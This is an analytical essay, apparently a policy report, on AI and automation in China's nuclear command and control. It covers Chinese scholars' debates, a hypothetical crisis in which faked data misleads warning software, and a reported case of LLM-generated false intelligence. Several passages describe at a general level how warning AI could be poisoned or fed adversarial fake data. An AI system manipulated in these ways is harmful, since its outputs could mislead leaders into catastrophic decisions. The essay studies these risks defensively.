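Corruption also gives Xi a reason to distrust automated launch systems. Investigators detained the head of China's largest missile manufacturer and looked into several officials of the state nuclear company. The Pentagon has suggested a link between the Rocket Force dismissals and fraud in building missile silos. If Xi suspects that contractors cheated him on silos, he has little reason to trust launch software from the same industry. An automated retaliation system also couldn't be fully tested without a nuclear attack, whereas Xi can dismiss a general he doubts.

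The purges might still encourage automation of the staff work around the decision, because inexperienced staff may lean more heavily on software that sorts warnings and proposes options. Lin and colleagues found that by February only 11 of 52 key military posts had confirmed holders, while acting officers filled 23. They list two leaders of the Joint Operations Command Centre, which probably relays nuclear orders, as purged or potentially purged. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that new full generals had taken over key commands, but many other senior posts still appeared to have acting or unconfirmed holders. Orders still seem to pass down normally, but Lin and colleagues doubt whether these officers could manage an unexpected accident or crisis.

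The smaller commission poses a different problem for the argument from party control. Xi heads both bodies that must authorise nuclear use, and only one general now sits with him on the commission. The party's tradition of strict control stops officers from acting without their leaders' approval, but it offers much less protection against a chairman who decides he wants a retaliation system that only he can switch on.

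## The case that AI could make nuclear decisions safer, and the Chinese experts who doubt it

Software that only advises a leader could help him without reducing his authority. Some Chinese scholars hope it would make leaders less likely to launch before they know what is happening, but these scholars have also explained how the technology could help cause a nuclear war.

### How better information could help

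Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng made the optimistic case in their 2018 report for Tsinghua University. Nuclear rivals often distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. According to Saalman, Chen and Zhu argue that more efficient reconnaissance would give the rivals' leaders more credible information. If American bombers took off during a crisis, a Chinese leader who knew nothing else might fear a first strike. He would have a reason to wait if software had searched thousands of satellite images overnight and found nothing unusual at American missile and submarine bases.

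Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University described several benefits in a 2022 article that Saalman also summarises. AI could make early warning more reliable, so that leaders would be less likely to mistake something harmless for an attack. It could also improve warning and command systems, and autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. It is odd to count better delivery vehicles as a reduction in risk, since they are also better first-strike weapons. Zhang also thought that AI could make reviews of nuclear arsenals more efficient, which would help arms control agreements bind their members.

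Chen and Zhu also think AI could help monitor nuclear facilities during disarmament. This is probably the safest of the proposed uses, because inspectors have weeks or months to check whatever the software flags. But China has never accepted a treaty limit on the number of its warheads, so for now there is little to verify.

The argument about time bears most directly on the pressure to launch early. According to China Brief, writers in China's *Journal of Intelligence* expect software to screen warning data quickly and suggest responses. As in the Soviet case, faster machines would leave people more time to think. If software did in one minute what takes officers six, a leader facing a submarine-launched missile would have up to 14 minutes to decide instead of nine.

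Whether saving time calms a crisis depends on who is saving it and why. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Science wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports their claim, citing a *New York Times* review of more than 100 Chinese studies. A commander who wants to hit a missile truck before it moves has reason to decide that quickly, but a leader waiting for confirmation of an attack does not.

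Some Chinese writers also hope that software will correct commanders' habits of mind. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, translate one author who thinks it could free commanders from "fixed logical thinking" based on limited experience. Another wants a command system that puts a probability on every possible outcome. Both were writing about military command in general. A second opinion from such software might be valuable to a leader whose generals are afraid to contradict him, but the engineers who build it may be just as afraid.

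### The same scholars on the dangers

Chen and Zhu's report also argues that AI makes nuclear war more likely. They wrote that AI could cause trouble just by weakening the credibility of retaliation, even if it didn't make a disarming strike possible. They pointed to Chinese and Russian fears that American technology could track their missile trucks. Such fears would put leaders under more pressure to strike first or lead them to build more dangerous weapons, and the resulting arms race could force countries to deploy unsafe AI systems. A country might eventually have to choose between attacking too early and losing the war.

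The two halves of the report are hard to reconcile because they depend on the same capability. The kind of satellites and software that can show Beijing that American missiles haven't moved could also show Washington where China's missile trucks are. Better reconnaissance therefore calms a crisis only if the forces it finds can survive an attack. This may be why Chen and Zhu, when they argued that the instability was "not completely unsolvable", gave the example of a country strengthening its silos to withstand a first strike.

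Chen and Zhu suggested other remedies. A country could attack the enemy's detection devices or deceive them, for example with adversarial networks, a kind of AI that can produce convincing fake data. Successful deception would protect China's missiles, but it would also destroy the credible information that was supposed to keep both sides calm. Chen and Zhu acknowledged that such measures could intensify the rivalry and lead to accidental escalation.

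Zhang Dongdong's article is also partly pessimistic. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan, 2026) cites it, together with work by Horowitz, for the "black box" problem, in which neither side can tell what the other's AI bases its decisions on or predict what it will do. Software that improved China's own warning could therefore make China harder for Washington to understand and predict. China Brief cites a third work from 2022, by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, only on the dangers, when it describes the threat from drone swarms.

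### Two opposite ways for advice to fail

Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, argued in April 2025 that building AI into nuclear command would raise the risk of escalation. According to China Brief, he warned that miscalculation, system weaknesses and unintended escalation all become more likely as AI spreads through nuclear infrastructure. These problems could arise even if AI had no authority to launch weapons, so his objection also applies to software that only advises.

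Saalman reports that Lu Chuanying, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, argued in a 2025 article that opaque nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and lead people to doubt the systems' conclusions in an emergency. An author whom Su and Yuan translate similarly writes that if a system can't explain its instruction, "humans are unlikely to believe it". The software would then save no time, because the leader and his staff would spend the extra minutes arguing about whether to trust it.

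Two Chinese military institutes warned of nearly the opposite problem in a 2026 study. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), which draws on the same *New York Times* investigation, reports their concern that algorithms could amplify false or misleading data during a crisis. Leaders who believed an inaccurate assessment might then make catastrophic decisions.

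Chinese writers describe several ways false data could get into an AI system. An enemy could contaminate the data used to train the software, or change the appearance of its missile launchers. Somebody could fake a recording of a foreign leader and leak it to an intelligence service. Data could also be bad without any deception, since nobody has records of real nuclear attacks to train a system on. One author in Su and Yuan's collection complains that command software has too few examples to learn from, and too few labeled right or wrong. Another proposes filling the gap with data from online war games, but a warning system trained that way would reflect the assumptions of the games' designers.

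Lu's view implies that leaders will ignore good advice from AI, while the military institutes' view implies that they will follow bad advice. A country that ignores a real warning loses whatever missiles the attack destroys, but it can still retaliate with the rest. Believing a false warning could start a nuclear war. A leader who is confident in his second strike can therefore risk distrusting the AI, but one who expects a disarming strike to destroy most of his missiles is more likely to believe a false alarm.

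### A crisis in which a person decides

Imagine that China and the United States have been fighting a conventional war over Taiwan for two days. Chinese intelligence picks up a fake recording, planted by somebody, of an American admiral ordering a nuclear strike on Beijing. Software transcribes it and raises the threat level in a database that other programs use.

An hour later, a satellite detects three missiles rising from the western Pacific. They carry conventional warheads, but the program that classifies launches factors in the threat level and labels them "probably nuclear." A second program, which uses the same database to estimate American intentions, reports that an attack on the leadership has begun. A third predicts where the missiles will land. Their path so far is consistent with several targets, and the program ranks Beijing first because of the threat level.

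Seven minutes before the predicted impact, the leader sees three reports that agree, a 94% probability of nuclear attack, and two options. He can fire at American bases in the Pacific or at both those bases and American cities. Waiting appears only in a note at the bottom, beside an estimate of how many silos China would lose. When he asks whether the system is reliable, the duty officer says it has been right in every exercise. He chooses the smaller option, believing that he has shown restraint.

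A human has made the decision, as Xi and Biden agreed one should, but software has shaped every fact and option he was given. The fake recording is a corrupted input. The duty officer's answer shows automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's artificial intelligence centre, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that people are especially prone to this bias in a crisis, when they are short of time and under extreme stress.

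The leader also suffers from anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first number or suggestion he receives. If he doubts the 94%, he may lower it to 80%, when he should ask why the United States would try to disarm China with three missiles. The list of options anchors him too. Chinese writers have studied Deep Green, an American military project in which software would draw up plans and the commander would choose the best one, "without having to care about the specific details". Choosing well from the list would not have helped in this crisis, because the best course was to wait, and that was not on the list.

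The three reports agree, but they should count as little more than one, because their alarming conclusions all come from the same fake recording. Suppose the leader starts out thinking that a nuclear attack is 1% likely, and that each report is ten times as likely to appear if the attack is real as if it isn't. One such report should raise his estimate to about 9%, and three independent reports should raise it to about 91%. Since these three share a source, the second and third should hardly move him, and his estimate should stay close to 9%.

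Better software could have prevented this. A program designed to check for false alarms might have recognised the recording as a fake and flagged that three missiles are far too few for a disarming strike. It could also have estimated how many of the leader's missile trucks would survive if he waited. This is roughly what the optimists hope for, and nothing in the technology rules it out. Whether it happens depends on whether the military asks for software that checks alarms or only for software that raises them faster.

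### American warnings and a near miss

Shanahan thinks it is fairly easy to forbid a machine to launch nuclear weapons, and much harder to keep track of how AI influences the people who can launch them. He points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, and that a huge number of conventional sensors and networks feed into the nuclear system or could. Errors could spread from one system to another, and leaders might not know that AI had shaped their view of the situation.

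He considers language models an underestimated risk for this reason. An analyst might use one for a report unrelated to nuclear weapons, and that report might then feed into a broader assessment that nuclear planners use, with no note of where it came from. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. In 2025 he judged the best models too brittle and opaque for such work. They have improved a great deal since, but his worry about trust still applies, because people tend to check a system less carefully once it is nearly always right.

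Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, the monitoring of arms control agreements, and the safety of warheads, but he expects the risks of much faster decisions or less human involvement to outweigh the benefits. He also wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. That is hard to reconcile with his own quotation from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making".

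Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in California, makes a similar argument more bluntly. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026) reports his view that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will shape everything a leader relies on to decide whether to launch. Al Bayan describes AI as already having this influence. That goes beyond the public evidence, at least for China, and Reiner's remark is more convincing as a forecast.

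A mistake of the kind Shanahan described nearly led to a confrontation between the United States and China in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report, circulated across the US military, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate it, according to Biddle's *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026). American forces prepared to intercept and board the ship. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026).

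It isn't clear how much the model contributed to the error. The story relies on four anonymous sources, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo. People caught the mistake in time, which counts in favour of human control. But a boarding operation takes at least hours to plan, while a missile warning would have left them only minutes.

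Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments on British citizens and MPs offer only indirect evidence about automation bias, because participants faced a machine's threat and never received its advice. The citizens thought an accidental launch more likely when a machine was in charge, so people don't automatically trust machines with nuclear weapons. An officer who has watched a warning system succeed in every exercise may trust it more. A more direct test would give experienced officers the same ambiguous warning, and give some of them a machine's assessment too, with half of the assessments wrong. Comparing officers who received wrong assessments with those who received none would show how much harm bad advice does. The results for officers who received correct assessments would show whether the benefits of good advice outweigh that harm.

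### What the debate reveals about Beijing

Su and Yuan find an apparent consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some military officers that, at the strategic level, AI should only assist in command and people should keep the final decision. This is modest evidence against China automating retaliation. But these views are unofficial, and a system like the one in the imagined crisis would be fully consistent with them.

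Published articles may also reflect Chinese authors' reading more than their government's plans. Saalman notes that much of this literature draws on Western writings. Su and Yuan give the example of two military analysts whose list of nuclear uses of AI follows a 2019 article by the Western scholar James Johnson. When such analysts repeat a Western warning about automation bias, it doesn't necessarily mean anyone in the Rocket Force has encountered the problem.

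AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a dialogue between American and Chinese experts whose work helps inform official discussions. The experts warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave either government with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which published Chen and Zhu's report, told the *New York Times* that the risks of AI weigh heavily in Beijing's calculations. He may well be right, but Noude points out that the newspaper's investigation included no official statement from Beijing.

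Xi chaired a meeting on military uses of AI in July 2026, so the subject has his attention, but the meeting doesn't show whether he shares the critics' doubts. We can more safely infer only that parts of the Chinese military understand how AI could mislead a leader in a crisis, since two of its institutes have described the risk in a study. The officers who buy and run the warning software may never have read it.

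## How much of the command system is already automated?

China decided to automate its nuclear command more than fifty years ago, long before it had warning satellites. According to Cunningham, some time after 1973 the Central Military Commission and the General Staff Department told the missile force to develop an automated command system that the rest of the military would later adopt. The force may have suited the task because it was new and answered directly to the commission.

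### From a Chinese keyboard to a mobile network

At first, the engineers' computers were unreliable, and nobody had a good way of entering thousands of Chinese characters into them. A research institute inside the missile force had solved both problems by the end of the 1970s. During a test launch in October 1985, the force tried out a microcomputer that handled Chinese characters. It sent the commander's spoken instructions as text to the people who had to carry them out. The force certified the machine after the test and used others like it as the nodes of a command network. It then connected several other types of computer, borrowing standards from an American network.

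The 1991 Gulf War made the work more urgent. Zhejiang Online (2016) profiles Liu Zhong, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology who was a young officer-engineer at the time of the war. He was struck that American forces combined command, control, communications and intelligence in one system, while China's artillery still calculated its fire with slide rules and pocket calculators. The missile force was ahead of the artillery, but after the war it too began building a broader system that handled intelligence, electronic warfare and operational support as well as transmitting orders.

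This system reached missile units across the force in about 1998. A dedicated fibre-optic network probably began operating the next year, and the force also seems to have used civilian cables. In 1994, military leaders had proposed that the civilian government take the lead in modernising communications, with the military using the same network in wartime. Cunningham thinks military budget cuts very likely influenced this choice.

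Fibre-optic cable is hard to jam, but it can't stay connected to a missile truck on the move. In the 2000s the force corrected faults in the 1998 system and built a mobile version for its road-mobile missiles, choosing a design only after more than two years of discussion and trials in different environments. A command system for all the armed forces became operational in 2012. Zhejiang Online reported in January 2016 that troops had begun receiving another system, which people in Liu's field had spent five years developing to help the services fight together. This latest system may matter little for nuclear weapons, since nuclear orders probably bypass the joint regional commands.

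Much of the history up to the 2000s comes from a volume that the missile force's political department published in 2008 to celebrate the force's progress. The book is a poor source for how well systems worked, though a reasonable one for when they arrived. Its mentions of unreliable computers and later "inadequacies" make it more believable.

This chronology also suggests that fear of a disarming strike was not the only reason China automated. A Chinese leader in 1973 had good reason to fear a Soviet attack, and an automated network would have helped the force retaliate. But the network also served the commission's wish to control the missiles directly, and the push in the 1990s followed a conventional war. China would probably have computerised its missile force even if it had felt safe, because every large military did.

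### What the network does

The 2004 missile force textbook is the main source on what the network does. Cunningham takes three functions from it: sending commands, combining intelligence, and monitoring launches in real time. A commander in Beijing or at a missile base can issue an order to a mobile brigade, see and hear the launch preparations, and call up intelligence, maps and weather data. The weather data is useful because wind and lightning can delay a launch. A commander who can see the site also doesn't have to rely on a nervous subordinate's account of why a missile isn't ready.

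The network carries orders in code and helps match missiles to missions. Matching is harder for a country that plans to retaliate than for one that plans to strike first, because the retaliating country can't know beforehand which of its missiles will survive. Suppose a unit has six launchers and four targets, each needing one missile. There are 360 ways to assign them (6 × 5 × 4 × 3), though range, readiness and location rule out many. If an attack then destroys two launchers, staff must start again with the four that remain, perhaps while moving to a new site. A computer can work out the new assignments in a moment with ordinary arithmetic and a list of rules.

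*Design and Implementation of Mission Planning System of Conventional Missile Operational*, by Yang, Liu and colleagues at the Second Artillery Engineering University, describes software of this kind for conventional missiles. The software has four parts: a mission editor, a planner, a combat scenario editor, and a tool for evaluating the finished plan. The university's name suggests that the paper dates from about 2016 or earlier. The design shows that the missile force's own engineers knew how to automate planning. It is unclear whether nuclear brigades have comparable software. They may need less of it, because a nuclear plan against a few fixed targets changes less often than a conventional campaign.

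Skip-echelon command, which lets Beijing send orders directly to a launch company, is the network's most important feature for nuclear retaliation. Up to four headquarters may stand between the commission's command centre and the company: the Rocket Force, the base, the brigade and the battalion. If an attack leaves each with a 70% chance of still working, an order that has to pass through all four has only a 24% chance of arriving (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Adding a direct link that also has a 70% chance of working raises the chance that the order arrives by at least one route to about 77%. If each headquarters needs two minutes to receive, check and pass on the order, the direct link also saves eight minutes.

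These invented numbers overstate the system's reliability because they treat each failure as independent. A strike that destroyed the command centre in Beijing would stop the order on both routes, and heavy jamming could block several links at once. Skip-echelon command protects the order against the loss of intermediate headquarters, but not of the top leadership.

Sending an order straight to the launch company also removes a safeguard. Officers at each level in between can notice that an order makes no sense, or ask the level above to repeat it. Without them, the order reaches one small crew, who have to rely on its code to know that it is real. An intruder who could imitate Beijing convincingly would have far fewer people to fool. Party leaders who bypass their officers become more dependent on the codes and on whoever maintains the computers.

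Missile force newspaper reports from 2014, cited by Cunningham, describe four separate computer networks at brigade headquarters: one only for command, a general military information network, an office network, and the internet. This separation makes it harder for someone who breaks into an office computer to reach the launch orders. It also means that new software in a brigade's office need not be connected to its weapons. However, the reports don't establish that nuclear and conventional orders travel on different networks.

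Each nuclear brigade also depends on a communications regiment, whose troops practise working under interference by rapidly changing radio frequencies or switching from wireless and satellite links to cable. This training suggests that the force doesn't expect the network to repair itself.

### A launch on state television

A 2013 Chinese state television documentary gives the most concrete public picture of how an order leads to a launch. In the nuclear counterattack procedure it describes, a short code reaches dispersed missile units in under a minute. The code is too short to contain a full set of targets and flight paths, so presumably the units already have the plans and the code identifies which one to carry out. Headquarters can follow the preparations on the network. At the end, a commander enters the launch command, and the system ignites the missile automatically.

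"Automatic ignition" is less alarming than it sounds, because the sequence begins when a person enters the command. The steps that follow are automated because, in any large missile, they have to happen within fractions of a second of each other, which no crew could manage by hand. According to Blair, the Soviet Perimeter system did not need local crews to enter a command.

Having a person at the launch controls is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the commander who enters the command is carrying out someone else's decision. If a computer in Beijing ever generated the order by itself, with a valid code, he would have no way to tell. His role rules out a machine that fires the missile with no human help, but it doesn't show how leaders, or software, arrived at the order.

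The brigade in the footage was also a conventional one. The footage is useful evidence about the network, which went to both conventional and nuclear missile units, but it leaves out the steps specific to nuclear weapons, such as fetching stored warheads and unlocking them, which could take hours. The "under a minute" figure therefore measures how fast a message travels between working radios and computers, not how long China needs to retaliate. Nothing suggests that anyone measured it under the conditions that follow a nuclear attack.

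### Where machine learning begins

Nearly everything described so far is command automation in the older sense, which means computers, data links and fixed procedures. A programmer specifies what such a system does in each case. When it fails, it typically loses, delays or garbles a message, and the receiving computer can often detect the fault and have the message sent again.

In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give a program many examples, and it adjusts its own settings until its answers match the right ones. It can then classify cases that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a faint radar track that partly resembles a missile and partly a satellite. But its mistakes look just like its correct answers, unlike the nonsense that results when a relay corrupts an order. If the program misclassifies a weather balloon as a missile, it still outputs "missile" and a confidence percentage.

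Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, fall between the two. *Target Recognition Method of Ballistic Mission Based on Experts Trust* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), a paper from China's Air Force Early Warning Academy, describes one meant to recognise a ballistic missile when its sources of evidence disagree. The standard method, Dempster–Shafer, multiplies the sources' degrees of belief, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest so that they total one.

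That last step can go badly wrong. In an example adapted from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, a radar assigns a 99% chance that an object is a warhead and a 1% chance that it is debris. An infrared sensor assigns a 99% chance that it is a decoy and a 1% chance that it is debris. Debris is the only answer both sensors allow, with a combined weight of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The method discards everything else as contradictory and scales 0.0001 up to 1, so it concludes that the object is certainly debris, even though each sensor put the chance of that at only 1%. Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by having the expert system sort the evidence into conflicting and non-conflicting groups before combining it.

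Three of the same researchers, Li Changxi, Zhou Yan and Guo Ge, published a neural-network method for the same task with others in 2017. Richter and Tom cite it as one of several Chinese studies that merge measurements from many sensors into a single output. The research moved quickly, from rules to neural networks within about a year. An officer can read a rule for which sensor to believe when two disagree, and object to it, but he can't read the thousands of numerical settings in which a neural network stores its version of that rule.

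Chinese engineers seem to worry more about missing a real attack than about false alarms. Richter and Tom mention a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence, which found that the writings focused mostly on preventing false negatives, meaning real threats that a system fails to spot. American military analysts had different priorities. The Chinese focus is consistent with China's fear of losing its missiles on the ground, but the writings cover artificial intelligence in general, and engineers who design a detector naturally begin by trying to make it detect things.

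None of these papers shows that a neural network now processes data in China's missile warning system, but they come from institutions that could influence it. The Early Warning Academy trains the officers who operate such systems, so its research is more likely to be used in them than a civilian university's.

### What the SIPRI survey found

Saalman's 2026 survey for SIPRI is the broadest public inventory of artificial intelligence in China's nuclear and nuclear-related systems, covering missiles, bombers, satellites, drones, warning systems and war games. Saalman chose the systems with "the strongest potential for AI integration" and says that details of the AI in them are not always available, so a system's inclusion does not prove that it uses AI.

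Her wording is firmer in the executive summary than in the chapter itself. In the summary, she writes that China has integrated "decision making and situational awareness" in radars, early warning platforms and two bombers, the H-6N and the H-20. In the chapter, she writes that the bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The summary also lists the DF-26 missile among the systems in which China has integrated new functions, but in the chapter she argues only that pattern recognition would be useful for helping the missile hit moving ships.

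Some of her entries have better evidence than a foreign analyst's guess. In 2015 the state-owned missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation began work on using deep learning to recognise targets and on combining data from several radars, and a Chinese newspaper reported this in 2018. The work is close to what assessing a missile attack would require, but the same technique would also help the company's missiles recognise their targets.

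Saalman also lists contracts, which are better evidence than research papers because somebody in the military paid for something. Most of them date from 2020:

- The Strategic Support Force, which ran military satellites and cyber operations until China dissolved it in 2024, reportedly ordered an AI platform for "threat sensing and early warning" from a company called EverSec. The threats are cyberattacks. A careless reader could easily take this for a missile warning system.
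- The ground force gave a contract to 4Paradigm, which advertises a machine-learning platform for decision making and modelling. The advertisement describes what the company sells, and the army may have bought something else.
- Space industry institutes and Strategic Support Force units ordered systems for analysing images and combining data from several sources, to go on satellites. These come nearest to nuclear warning, but satellites that photograph ships and bases do a different job from those that watch for the heat of a rocket.

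Saalman relies for nearly all of these contracts on one study, which Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy published in 2021 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The contracts in it date from 2020, when the language models that now write software and analyse intelligence barely existed, so they are a poor guide to what China's military buys today. Saalman also doesn't name the Rocket Force among the buyers. It may have signed no such contracts, or it may keep them out of public view.

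The survey's more recent examples concern training and office work. Strategic Support Force researchers connected an experimental military AI to two commercial Chinese language models to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. The company DataExa supplies the military with a war-gaming program called AlphaWar. According to a 2025 newspaper report, the military uses the Chinese model DeepSeek for non-combat support. A war game could shape how officers think about nuclear escalation years later, but it is well outside the command system.

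China's nuclear weapons designers at the Academy of Engineering Physics also do AI research. Saalman cites work in materials science, particle imaging, and simulations of debris from high-speed collisions. This work may help them understand warheads without another nuclear test, but has no obvious connection to who orders a launch.

Saalman finds that China's submarine-launched missiles, the JL-2 and JL-3, don't feature in its AI-related discussions. This is somewhat surprising, since submarines pose the hardest communications problem in the force. Secrecy could explain the absence, but it may also be that a submarine that can't receive a radio signal needs a better antenna or transmitter before it needs better software.

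The survey is good evidence that China's military wants artificial intelligence almost everywhere, but it offers much less evidence about nuclear command. Kania (2019) called *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges* an "initial assessment" of technologies that China might use in nuclear command. Seven years later, the public evidence is still mostly about possible uses.

### Newer signs, and a preference for speed

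A Rocket Force tender for software to run on a nuclear brigade's command network would be better evidence than anything in the survey. A patent would be weaker evidence, because it shows only that somebody invented a method, not that any unit uses it. The more recent public material is mainly research and foreign analysts' general judgements.

One example comes from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which designs space rockets and ballistic missiles. In *Research on Resilient Command and Control Technology for Grouped Equipment Systems*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied how to restore command quickly when a group of machines loses part of its control system in changing conditions. They don't describe nuclear forces, and the "equipment" could be drones, but the problem resembles the one that skip-echelon command solves for missile units. At present, a headquarters in Beijing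 can bypass a base that has stopped responding. Software that did this automatically would find a new route, and perhaps a new controlling post, without waiting for anyone to notice the loss.

Software that chooses which surviving headquarters takes charge comes much closer to deciding who may command nuclear weapons than software that only finds a new route for transmitting an order. If China ever applied such research to its nuclear forces, this difference would matter more than whether the software used machine learning.

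Foreign analysts rate China's command systems highly. Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, thinks China's military could use "highly resilient, advanced command information systems" in a future crisis while exploiting weaknesses in American and NATO systems. Her paper assesses the Chinese military in general and is part of a series on NATO's digital capabilities that Microsoft helped fund.

*Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture* (Logan and Saunders, 2025) finds that China has command structures able to process warning data rapidly, reach a decision and send out launch orders, though it doesn't appear to have moved to launching on warning. This supports the view that transmission is fast. But command structures include people and procedures, so the finding doesn't show how much of the work between the warning and the order is automated.

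The Rocket Force official praised for removing security measures is relevant here because he changed the command process itself. Richter and Tom's source for this story is a National Defense University item dated 21 November 2025, probably Logan and Saunders' study, which the university posted that day. The date is that of the American publication, so the praise may be older.

The effect of the change depends on what he removed. Replacing three separate logins with one before an operator could forward a message would save time and might do no harm. Removing a second officer's confirmation that an order was genuine would weaken negative control. Richter and Tom's short description fits either change. The Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, so the change may not have affected nuclear orders.

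Still, the case suggests how automation can advance without China's leaders deciding to hand power to machines. Engineers remove one delay at a time, each for a sensible reason, and their superiors reward them for it. Xi may insist that only he can order a launch while officers far below him shorten the checks on whether an order is real, and he would learn of the change only if somebody told him.

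The table grades the evidence for each of the five functions. "Confidence" refers to the claim in the second column, not to automation in general.

| Function | What China has automated | Best source | Date | Does it concern nuclear units? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites and radars detect missile launches; an older network detects nuclear explosions | U.S. Department of Defense for missile launches; Cunningham for explosions | 2025; 2019 | Yes, both support nuclear retaliation | High that the sensors exist; low on how much they do without an analyst |
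| Assessing | Researchers have built software that merges sensor data and classifies missiles; its use in the warning system is unproven | Richter and Tom | 2026, citing studies from 2017 onwards | It concerns warning of missile attack, not a particular unit | High for the research; low for operational use |
| Deciding | Commanders receive intelligence, maps and weather data by computer; planning software exists for conventional missiles; no public evidence of automated retaliation | Cunningham for the data; Yang and colleagues for planning | 2019, from a 2004 textbook; about 2016 or earlier | The data, probably; the planning software is conventional | Moderate for the data; low for AI that proposes nuclear options |
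| Transmitting | A computer network carries coded orders and can skip headquarters | Cunningham | 2019, from Chinese texts of 2004 and 2008 | Yes, the network serves the whole missile force | High |
| Executing | Ignition follows automatically after a commander enters the launch command | Chinese state television documentary | 2013 | The procedure was nuclear, but the brigade was conventional | Moderate for conventional units; low to moderate for nuclear ones |

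## Could China's nuclear forces survive a first strike?

How much China needs faster, automated command and control depends partly on how many of its nuclear weapons would still work after an American first strike. Nobody outside the Chinese and American governments can give a reliable number, and Chinese leaders may not have one either. But public evidence shows what the United States would have to destroy and which parts of the attack would be hard.

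### The force in 2026

As recently as 2019 China had about 290 warheads, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. The current estimate of about 620 comes from Kristensen and colleagues, whose force table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) divides it as follows:

| Part of the force | Launchers | Warheads | Can it reach the continental United States? |
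|---|---|---|---|
| New silos, for DF-31B missiles | 320 | 150 | Yes |
| Silos for the older DF-5 family | 23 | 71 | Yes |
| Trucks with intercontinental missiles (DF-31A, DF-31AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 | Yes |
| Trucks with intermediate-range missiles (DF-26) | 300, of which about a third have a nuclear role | 100 | No |
| Six submarines with JL-3 missiles | 72 | 72 | Partly, from waters near China |
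| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 | No |

The rows add up to 601 warheads. The other 19 are for launchers that haven't entered service yet.

China's nuclear force is less ready than its launcher numbers suggest. Kristensen and colleagues think China keeps most of its warheads in storage. They estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that only about 34 were on launchers in January 2026. They also think China has made only about half the warheads it will eventually assign to the new silos. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (2026), Schneider, a former Pentagon official, argues that official estimates of the arsenal are too low.

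The bombers matter least for retaliation against the United States, because they have a range of about 3,100 kilometres and depend on airfields that are easy to hit. They are more useful for signalling. Two of them flew a joint patrol with Russian bombers in November 2024, the first time China had sent nuclear-capable aircraft on such a patrol, according to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025*.

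On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The official announcement, Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026), did not name the type of missile. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 flying to its full range, more than 7,200 kilometres, for the first time. From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. A Chinese military expert interviewed by Guo and Liang (2026) in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* thinks it was the type shown at the September 2025 parade, with a range of over 8,000 kilometres. The Pentagon believes China has already replaced the JL-2 on its submarines, so it would be a slightly odd missile to demonstrate, though a navy might well use up old missiles this way.

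Tong Zhao told Wang (2026), in *What does China's submarine missile test mean for its nuclear triad expansion?*, that he thinks the launch was more a signal than a technical experiment. It showed that a Chinese submarine can launch a long-range missile, but it did not test whether the submarine could survive in wartime. China had notified Australia, Japan and New Zealand in advance, and the submarine was not under attack.

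### How an attacker could go after each part

Silos are the easiest part of the force to find, since anyone can see them on commercial satellite images, but destroying them would take many warheads. If the United States aimed two at each of the 320 new silos, it would use 640, more than a third of the roughly 1,800 that Stanciuc reports it has deployed. An attacker who can't tell which silos contain missiles has to hit the empty ones too. The silos therefore protect the rest of the force a little by using up warheads, even if very few of the missiles inside them would survive.

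Chinese experts have also worried for decades about precise conventional weapons, according to a 2021 Carnegie Endowment commentary. Zhang Yan of China's National Defense University argued in an article cited by the Jamestown Foundation's China Brief that long-range precision strikes could threaten an adversary's nuclear forces. An American president would presumably be much more willing to order such a strike than a nuclear one, especially since China's no-first-use pledge rules out a nuclear response.

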